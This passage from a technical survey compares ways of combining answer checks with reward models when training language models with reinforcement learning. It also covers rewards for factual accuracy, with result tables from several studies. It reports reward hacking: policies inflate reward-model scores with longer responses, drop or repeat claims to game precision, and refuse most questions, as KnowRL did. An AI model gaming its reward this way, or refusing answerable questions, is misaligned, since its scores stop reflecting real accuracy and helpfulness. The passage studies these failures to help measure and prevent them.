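| Preference only after a pass | 0.70 | 1.26 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Sum, 0.8 on the check | 0.89 | 1.09 | −0.78 | −1.19 |
| HERO, width 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.09 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| G3PO | 0.67 | 2.00 | −0.67 | −2.00 |

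The last three methods produce the same order, but G3PO separates A from B much more than the others do. In G3PO, preference has a large effect among responses with the same check result and no effect between responses with different results.

When fewer than half the responses pass, G3PO can reinforce the most preferred failing responses, even though it ranks by the check first. Training on the check alone would never do this. For example, if B had also failed, the order would be A, C, B, D, and C would get an advantage of 0.67 despite failing.

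G3PO also needs a check with only a few possible results. If the share of supported claims replaced pass/fail, A would outrank B by 0.95 to 0.90, regardless of preference. Since exact ties are rare with a detailed score, the preference signal would rarely affect the ranking. A developer who wants to use graded scores with G3PO has to group them into broad bands first.

### The G3PO ablation

Pronesti and colleagues compared the combinations on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight responses per problem, using a check on the final answer and a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 28.0.

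| Method | Signals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Check | 37.4 |
| GRPO | Process reward model | 36.4 |
| GRPO | Sum, 0.2 on the check | 36.0 |
| GRPO | Sum, 0.5 on the check | 37.5 |
| GRPO | Sum, 0.8 on the check | 39.5 |
| GDPO | Both | 37.6 |
| GOPO | Check | 36.0 |
| GOPO | Process reward model | 37.1 |
| G3PO | Both | 42.1 |

G3PO scored highest on all seven benchmarks in this comparison, beating the best weighted sum by 1.5 to 4.2 points on each. The equal sum and GDPO were barely better than the check alone, much as Tao and colleagues found for their sums. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could explain part of the differences, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap because G3PO led on every benchmark.

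Pronesti and colleagues attribute the gain to the strict priority of the check, but the experiment does not isolate this. They note that a sum with more than half the weight on the check never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, provided the other score lies between 0 and 1. On that assumption, the sum with a weight of 0.8 already gave the check strict priority, and G3PO still did 2.6 points better. That difference would have to come from the even spacing of the ranks or from chance. Applying GOPO's formula to the weighted sum could test this, since it would give nearly the same advantages as G3PO and should therefore score about the same. Comparing G3PO with HERO would show more directly whether even spacing is better than a narrow range.

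The medical results are less informative about how to combine signals, because the GRPO model trained without the process reward model. G3PO averaged 65.2 percent on medical questions and GRPO 62.7 percent. When Claude Opus 5 graded open-ended medical answers against rubrics, G3PO scored 48.1 percent and GRPO 45.4 percent. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, G3PO scored 59.5 percent, slightly below the 60.8 percent of a model trained with checks on each reasoning step. A learned score for reasoning steps may be unnecessary where a developer can check the steps directly.

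All the trained policies had 7 billion parameters. Pronesti and colleagues caution that their process reward models, which have 7 to 8 billion, may be worse at evaluating the outputs of larger, more capable policies.

### Exploiting the reward model in longer training

A reward model can be useful early in training and harmful later. Tao and colleagues trained a policy using only a maths reward model, on problems with hard-to-check answers. The average reward rose from below 5 to more than 30 in the first 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to less than 20 percent at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. With easy-to-check problems, accuracy rose to about 80 percent and stayed there. The reward model had been trained on easy-to-check problems, so the policy could probably exploit its errors more easily on unfamiliar ones.

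The collapse happened even though this reward model usually ranks answers well. On responses sampled during training, Tao and colleagues measured how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong one to the same problem. The median was 92 percent, but for about one problem in seven the ranking was close to random. A larger reward model did not clearly help HERO. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with one ten times the size raised accuracy from 62.0 to 62.8 percent on easy-to-check benchmarks but lowered it from 73.2 to 71.4 percent on a hard-to-check one.

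To test whether ranking the check first limits the damage, Pronesti and colleagues trained on maths for three times the usual number of steps, using G3PO and using GRPO on the summed rewards.

| Method | Training length | Accuracy | Process reward | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | Standard | 76.4 | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO on the sum | Three times | 74.8 | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Standard | 78.1 | 0.64 | 395 |
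| G3PO | Three times | 77.6 | 0.77 | 740 |

Accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the sum and by 0.5 points with G3PO. Both policies learned to increase their process reward by writing much longer responses that were no more accurate. G3PO reduced this exploitation but did not prevent it, and the difference between the two accuracy losses is small for a single run.

When all the responses to a problem get the same check result, the training signal still comes entirely from the reward model. In that case, G3PO ranks the responses by process reward alone. Such groups become more common as the policy improves, which may explain why responses kept getting longer. A developer can skip these groups, but then the policy learns nothing about style from them. Another option is to limit the number of steps that use the reward model, as DeepSeek did. The reward itself keeps rising, so a developer can tell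 when to stop by tracking accuracy and length on new prompts instead.

### When the check is wrong

Strict priority limits the damage from an unreliable reward model by letting the check override it, but Pronesti and colleagues acknowledge that this passes the check's errors to the policy in full. Suppose the fact-checker wrongly fails B, perhaps because it cannot find a source. G3PO then ranks the biographies A, C, B, D. B's advantage falls from 2 to −0.67, while C's rises to 0.67. An equal-weight sum gives the same order but penalizes B less, with an advantage of −0.25, because the raters' good opinion of B partly offsets the error.

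A false positive can do more harm. If the fact-checker wrongly passes C, G3PO gives it the maximum advantage of 2, so training reinforces the mostly wrong biography most strongly. A weighted sum would not help here, since the raters also like C. The raters' preferences can offset a fact-checking error only when the raters don't make the same mistake, and fluent false claims are likely to mislead both the fact-checker and the raters.

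How much this matters depends on the error rates a developer measures before training. On 250 hard-to-check maths problems, Tao and colleagues found that the best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected about 32 percent of correct ones. Strict priority would rank these correct answers below every accepted answer, whatever their reward model scores. With a low pass mark, the reward model accepted 92 percent of the correct answers but also 46 percent of the wrong ones. The reward model can therefore be useful for ordering the rejected answers, as HERO does, but not for overruling the check.

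Increasing HERO's width can relax the priority. If $b$ is more than 0.5, the ranges for passing and failing responses overlap, and a well-liked response that fails can outrank a disliked one that passes. With $b=0.6$, for example, C gets 0.6 and A gets 0.4. Tao and colleagues got their best results with much smaller widths, 0.05 on easy-to-check problems and 0.1 or 0.2 on mixed ones, but their checker made almost no false-positive errors.

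Strict priority may be the wrong choice even for a perfect check. With a pass mark of 0.8, a biography with 81 percent of its claims supported would outrank one with 79 percent, however much more useful readers found the second. Strict priority is reasonable for a maths answer, which is either right or wrong, but not for a score with an arbitrary cutoff. For a graded score such as the share of supported claims, a developer who wants a compromise should start with a weighted sum of bounded scores, choose the weight on held-out prompts, and reserve strict priority for failures that better style could not make up for.

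## A complete example: training for factual accuracy

Suppose a developer has a chat model trained on preference pairs and wants it to make fewer false claims in long answers without becoming less helpful. The developer needs a score for factual accuracy, a way to train on it, and a test that compares the new model with the model trained on preferences alone.

### Turning an answer into a score

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so most factuality scores start from single claims:

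1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each with one piece of information.
2. A search engine or document index retrieves passages about each claim.
3. A verifier model decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into a number.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses a passage that calls Yo-Yo Ma a renowned flutist, born in Paris in 1951. Of the three claims about his instrument, birthplace and birth year, only the birthplace is correct, since Ma plays the cello and was born in 1955.

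This share is the factual precision, which *FActScore* (2023) introduced as a measure for biographies. Other kinds of answers, such as advice and opinions, contain many sentences that can't be checked. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it.

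A second measure also counts detail. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, and a good answer to this kind of prompt should contain about $K$ correct claims, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\Big(1,\frac{S}{K}\Big),\qquad F1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

The table applies these formulas to the biographies with $K=20$, assuming that each of the original four makes 20 claims. It also includes a biography consisting of one true sentence and a version of C with 12 true sentences about the history of physics.

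| Response | Supported / total | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 / 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 18 / 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 8 / 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | 7 / 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| One sentence | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| C with padding | 20 / 32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Precision ranks the single sentence first. F1 corrects this, but it nearly doubles C's score for material unrelated to the scientist, even though C still contains all 12 of its false claims.

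### How a policy can raise the score by saying less

If the policy adds one more claim, with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected precision becomes $(S+p)/(T+1)$, which is an improvement only if $p$ is greater than the current precision. The policy can therefore raise its score by dropping any claim that is less certain than the average, until only the most certain claim remains. It can also score well by repeating a claim that is certain. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by stating ten times that he is human. The medical model paper *Baichuan-M3* (2026) groups similar claims and checks one representative of each group.

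F1 has the opposite weakness, because it can reward adding a claim that is probably false. As long as $S$ is below $K$, it simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$, so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.8, that threshold is 0.4, so adding a claim with a 45 percent chance of being correct raises the expected score.

For short questions, a policy can avoid errors by declining to answer. If a correct answer earns $a$, a wrong one $b$ and "I don't know" earns $c$, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

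$$\frac{c-b}{a-b}.$$

With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the threshold is one half. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of this kind can make a policy decline so often early in training that it never recovers. Small changes in $c$ can have large effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter Granite model never declined multiple-choice medical questions when $c$ was −0.5 and always declined when it was 0.3. At 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model declined 41 percent of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent.

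The same threshold can lead to very different refusal rates, depending on how the model is trained. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced KnowRL, which gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a refusal, so the threshold is two thirds. In four runs, refusals reached 97 to 100 percent. In a fifth run with the same rewards, but with supervised training first and a lower learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2 percent.

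Rewarding coverage alone is no safer. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found that policies rewarded for how much of a rubric their answers covered wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical prompts, such a policy won 10.6 percent of comparisons with the untrained model. When the reward also required each part of the answer to be necessary and correct, the policy won 68.0 percent.

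### Factuality scores as preference pairs

Of the studies below, Tian and colleagues' was the first to train on claim-level scores. They used Llama-1-7B to generate ten biographies of each of 296 people, scored them with FActScore, and trained with DPO on every pair of biographies of the same person that had unequal scores. This gives up to 13,320 pairs without human labels. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on people outside the training data.

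| Model | Correct claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 0.70 |
| Supervised training, then factuality pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-Chat, trained on human preferences | 19.0 | 6.4 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-Chat, then factuality pairs | 19.9 | 4.1 | 0.83 |

The number of correct claims increased in both cases, so the policy did not become more accurate by saying less. Tian and colleagues also paid people to check the Llama-1 model's answers. On biographies, the share of claims they judged correct rose from 58 to 85 percent, almost the same improvement that FActScore measured. On medical questions, the share rose by 18 points according to the human checkers and 27 points according to FActScore, so the automatic score overstated the improvement.

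The study did not measure helpfulness on general prompts, but training for factual accuracy may have made responses worse in other ways. GPT-4 rated the trained Llama-1 model as less conversational than the supervised model on 77.5 percent of 40 questions.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B with DPO on preference pairs for instruction following, factuality pairs, or both. The model itself judged instruction following, so no human preferences were involved. A retrieval-based checker scored factuality, and the factuality pairs covered only prompts that called for facts. The researchers dropped any pair whose responses differed too much in instruction following. The table shows win rates against the preference-only model on AlpacaEval and claim counts for biographies.

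| Training | Win rate | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.1 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Preference pairs | 50.0 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Factuality pairs | 40.8 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 |
| Both | 51.7 | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9 |
| Both, after factuality-aware supervised training | 51.2 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

Preference training added 3.5 correct claims per biography but also 8.2 false ones, a problem that an external score is meant to solve. Adding factuality pairs removed more than half of the extra false claims and kept the gain in helpfulness. In the last row, the supervised stage also trained the model on its own answers to factual prompts instead of human answers. Compared with training on preference pairs alone, the full method cut false claims by 19 percent and slightly increased correct ones.

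Lin and colleagues also tried adding the two scores before choosing pairs. This gave a win rate of 50.1 and a FActScore of 45.1, so it made little difference whether they summed the scores or made separate pairs from each.

The source of the responses mattered much more. In a pilot with Llama-2-7B, the untrained model had a FActScore of 39.1. DPO on pairs of its own biographies raised this to 41.6. When the winners instead came from a version of the model that could look facts up, the score fell to 23.5, even though those winners were more accurate. The model probably learned to state the kind of detail that a search provides without having the knowledge to get it right.

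Amatya and colleagues reproduced the full method at the same size, though with different reward models and a newer judge. Their version beat the preference-only model by 2.6 points on FActScore, compared with 5.6 in the original, and won only 37.7 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons with that model. The factual improvement seems real, but the claim that the method doesn't reduce helpfulness is doubtful.

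### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. They used the number directly, in a version of GRPO that subtracts only the group mean. Their reward is

$$\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the reference model's}],$$

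with a reward of −1 if the response has the wrong format. The first term is precision, the second rewards detail, and the third guards against irrelevant facts. The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero but also discourages very short answers. The one-sentence biography gets 0.50 from this term, while A gets 0.90.

Speed was an obstacle because the original VeriScore software took about two minutes per response. Running the steps in parallel cut this to less than five seconds, although the checker alone used 32 GPUs.

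The training data were about 7,000 synthetic prompts, 3,000 for supervised training and 4,000 for the next stage. For a DPO baseline, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of the 4,000 prompts and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision, provided that their lengths differed by no more than about 10 percent. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is based on GPT-4o's comparisons of each model's responses with those of the original model.

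| Training | Precision | Correct claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Supervised | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| DPO on precision | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| GRPO, precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| GRPO, all three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| GRPO, all three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

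One policy had the best precision and made more correct claims than nearly all the others, but it had the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a policy's response about the lawyer Leon Wildes stated that it had little information about him and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term to the reward lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate by 11 points. Training with this reward reduced the hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, from 55.0 percent to 31.9 percent.

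All of these results depend on automatic judges. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different judge models for training and evaluation, but both sets followed the VeriScore procedure, and nobody checked the final answers by hand.

### An all-or-nothing reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. They called this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, read the whole response at once, which made scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

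In theory, this reward encourages brevity even more than rewarding precision does. If each claim has an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, a response with 20 claims passes 36 percent of the time and one with a single claim passes 95 percent of the time. "I don't know" always passes, so the confidence needed to justify answering a short question is 100 percent. Only the KL penalty stops the policy from saying as little as possible.

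In one comparison, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers when that penalty was set to $\beta=0.001$, and tripling $\beta$ prevented this. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model still used the lower value, so the safe setting probably depends on the model. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10 percent.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on real user prompts from WildChat. For the DPO baseline, they paired the two of eight responses whose VeriScores differed most, again with similar lengths. The table shows the 8B model's share of false claims in long answers, its share of wrong short answers and, in the last column, its average over ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

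| Training | Long answers: false | Short answers: wrong | AlpacaEval | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO on VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO on the binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced errors most and had almost no effect on the AlpacaEval score, while the graded reward lowered that score by 12.5 points. On biographies, the policy trained on the binary reward made 13.6 claims on average instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy had mostly dropped false claims.

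On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, this policy declined to answer 55 percent of the questions. Correct answers fell from about 20 to 18 percent of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 percent. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was the same as before training, so the policy had not lost factual knowledge.

The two rewards differ in what they penalize as well as in how many values they can take. VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing about it, while the binary check penalizes only contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested these differences separately. Answers still became less useful when VeriScore was converted to pass or fail at 0.5, and also when a graded score was based only on contradictions. A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier pushed the policy toward styles that the verifier rated highly. The binary check's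 advantage therefore seems to come from combining a whole-response check for contradictions with a strict pass mark.

### What the pairwise baselines show

Both studies from 2025 trained DPO on scores from the same kind of checker as their graded reward, which makes them the most useful evidence on whether the form of the signal matters. Their results look contradictory:

| Study | Training on the graded score | Change in precision | Change in helpfulness |
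|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | DPO | +22.8 | −12.2 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | GRPO, precision only | +24.7 | −6.5 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | DPO | +8.5 | −1.7 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | GRPO | +21.3 | −12.5 |

Helpfulness is the win rate against the original model in the first study and the AlpacaEval score in the second, so values in the last column can be compared only within a study.

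Training on pairs improved precision nearly as much as training on scores in the first study, but much less in the second. Every method that raised precision by more than 20 points also made answers less helpful, whether it used pairs or scores. Optimizing hard for a claim-level score seems to cause this loss of helpfulness, and DPO in the second study avoided it largely by changing the model less.

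In the first study, the best GRPO policy had a win rate 16.6 points above DPO's, but this comparison is misleading because DPO never received the relevance judgment. GRPO trained on precision alone was only 5.7 points ahead, so about two thirds of the gap came from the relevance term rather than from using scores directly.

Even the remaining gap may not be due only to the form of the signal, because DPO used a fixed dataset while GRPO sampled new responses. The missing experiment is online DPO on VeriScore pairs, which would also sample new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for maths and chat and found that new responses explained most or all of the difference, so the same may be true for factual accuracy.

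*EvidenceRL* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on medical diagnosis. GRPO raised the share of predictions that were both correct and supported by evidence from 31.8 to 61.6 percent, and DPO raised it to only 37.9 percent. This comparison has a similar limitation, because the DPO pairs came from several models, and the pilot by Lin and colleagues shows how harmful other models' responses can be.

### Later tests of these methods

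In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with both the VeriScore reward and the binary reward. The table gives the average F1 over five benchmarks, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 37.9 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| GRPO-style training on VeriScore | 59.9 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
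| Same, binary reward | 59.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Supervised training on filtered answers | 63.2 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models. The choice of measure does not explain the lack of improvement. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that total claims in biographies fell by half while correct claims stayed constant. That change must raise F1, from about 0.35 to 0.51 at $K=20$. Luo and colleagues measured an F1 of 39.9 before training and 40.1 after on biographies with Qwen3-8B. The effect of the binary reward evidently depends on the training setup.

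The last row shows Luo and colleagues' own method, which uses the score to write better training examples. VeriScore labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 removes or softens the parts of the answer that came from unreliable steps. The model then learns to produce the labels and the filtered answer by ordinary supervised training. This method beat training with either reward on every model, so a developer should try it as a baseline before running online training.

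Amatya and colleagues are more pessimistic. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published factuality methods, and almost none of the results were significantly better than the starting model. Training with the reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised precision by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual prompts. That run used only about a tenth as many training steps as the original study and updated only a small set of added weights, so it shows that the method needs a lot of compute, not that it fails.

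More worryingly, they found that about two fifths of the long answers from each method contained claims that were true but did not address the prompt, and that the reward rose with the number of such claims. Training may not be the cause, however, since the untrained model's precision also fell when irrelevant claims were removed. It fell by 7 points on biographies and 13 on general prompts, compared with 4 and 15 for the model trained on this reward.

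The clearest success checked by human assessors comes from a narrower task, customer support. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) rewarded agents for making claims backed by company documents or customer records they had looked up, and for covering the verified facts in earlier staff replies. Assessors found unsupported claims in 0.6 percent of answers after GRPO, compared with 5.0 percent after supervised training alone. Checking is easier in this task because the agent can look up the relevant facts and the assessor can see the same evidence.

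### The acceptance test

A developer should compare the model with one trained on preferences alone, from the same starting point and with the same prompts and number of steps. Comparing it with the starting model would hide the false claims that preference training adds. The developer should also set the pass marks before seeing the results. The pass marks in the table are examples and should be adjusted to suit the model's intended use.

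| Measure on new prompts | Example of a pass mark | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per answer, with a new checker | At least 15 percent fewer | Exploiting the training checker |
| Correct and relevant claims per answer | No more than 5 percent fewer | Brevity, padding |
| Correct answers as a share of all short questions | No more than 2 points lower | Refusal |
| Learned preference score and answer length | No clear drop in score or jump in length | Loss of style, rambling |
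| Human comparison | Win rate reliably above 45 percent | Errors shared by all automatic judges |
| Maths, coding and instruction following | No more than 2 points lower on any | Damage to other skills |

The evaluation should use a checker that was not used in training, with a different model to extract claims, a different verifier and, if possible, different evidence. Amatya and colleagues found that checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Scores from different checkers are therefore not comparable, but a real improvement should appear with both the training checker and the new one.

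People should also check a sample of the claims that the checker accepted and rejected. Amatya and colleagues audited 300 of VeriScore's decisions. Among the claims on which both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of those it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. Wrongly rejected claims affect a comparison between models if one model writes more about obscure subjects, where evidence is harder to find.

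A model's accuracy on the questions it attempts can rise even as it answers fewer questions correctly, because this measure leaves out refusals. On a set of 500 hard questions, the released KnowRL model scored 5.7 percent and its starting model scored 2.0 percent. But the released model refused 93 percent of the questions and got only two right, compared with nine for the starting model. Counting correct, wrong and declined answers separately shows both the refusals and the drop in correct answers. The test should also include easy questions, since declining those has no benefit.

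Human raters who don't check facts may prefer C to A, so the developer needs two judgments. One group chooses the answer it would rather receive, and another checks the claims against sources. A measured win rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 comparisons and about 5 with 400. Fact-checking is the expensive part. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier project in which professionals took about nine minutes to check each biography, and checking 505 of them cost about $2,000. At those rates, checking 100 answers from each model would take about 30 hours and cost roughly $800, much less than most training runs.

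On the published figures, the method of Lin and colleagues would pass the tests for false claims, correct claims and helpfulness, though a language model judged helpfulness. In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, its win rate of 37.7 percent would fail. The binary reward meets the thresholds for long answers but narrowly misses the threshold for short questions, because it reduced correct PopQA answers by about 2.4 points while reducing wrong ones by 44 points. A developer of a medical assistant would probably accept that trade and relax the threshold, while a developer of a quiz game might not.
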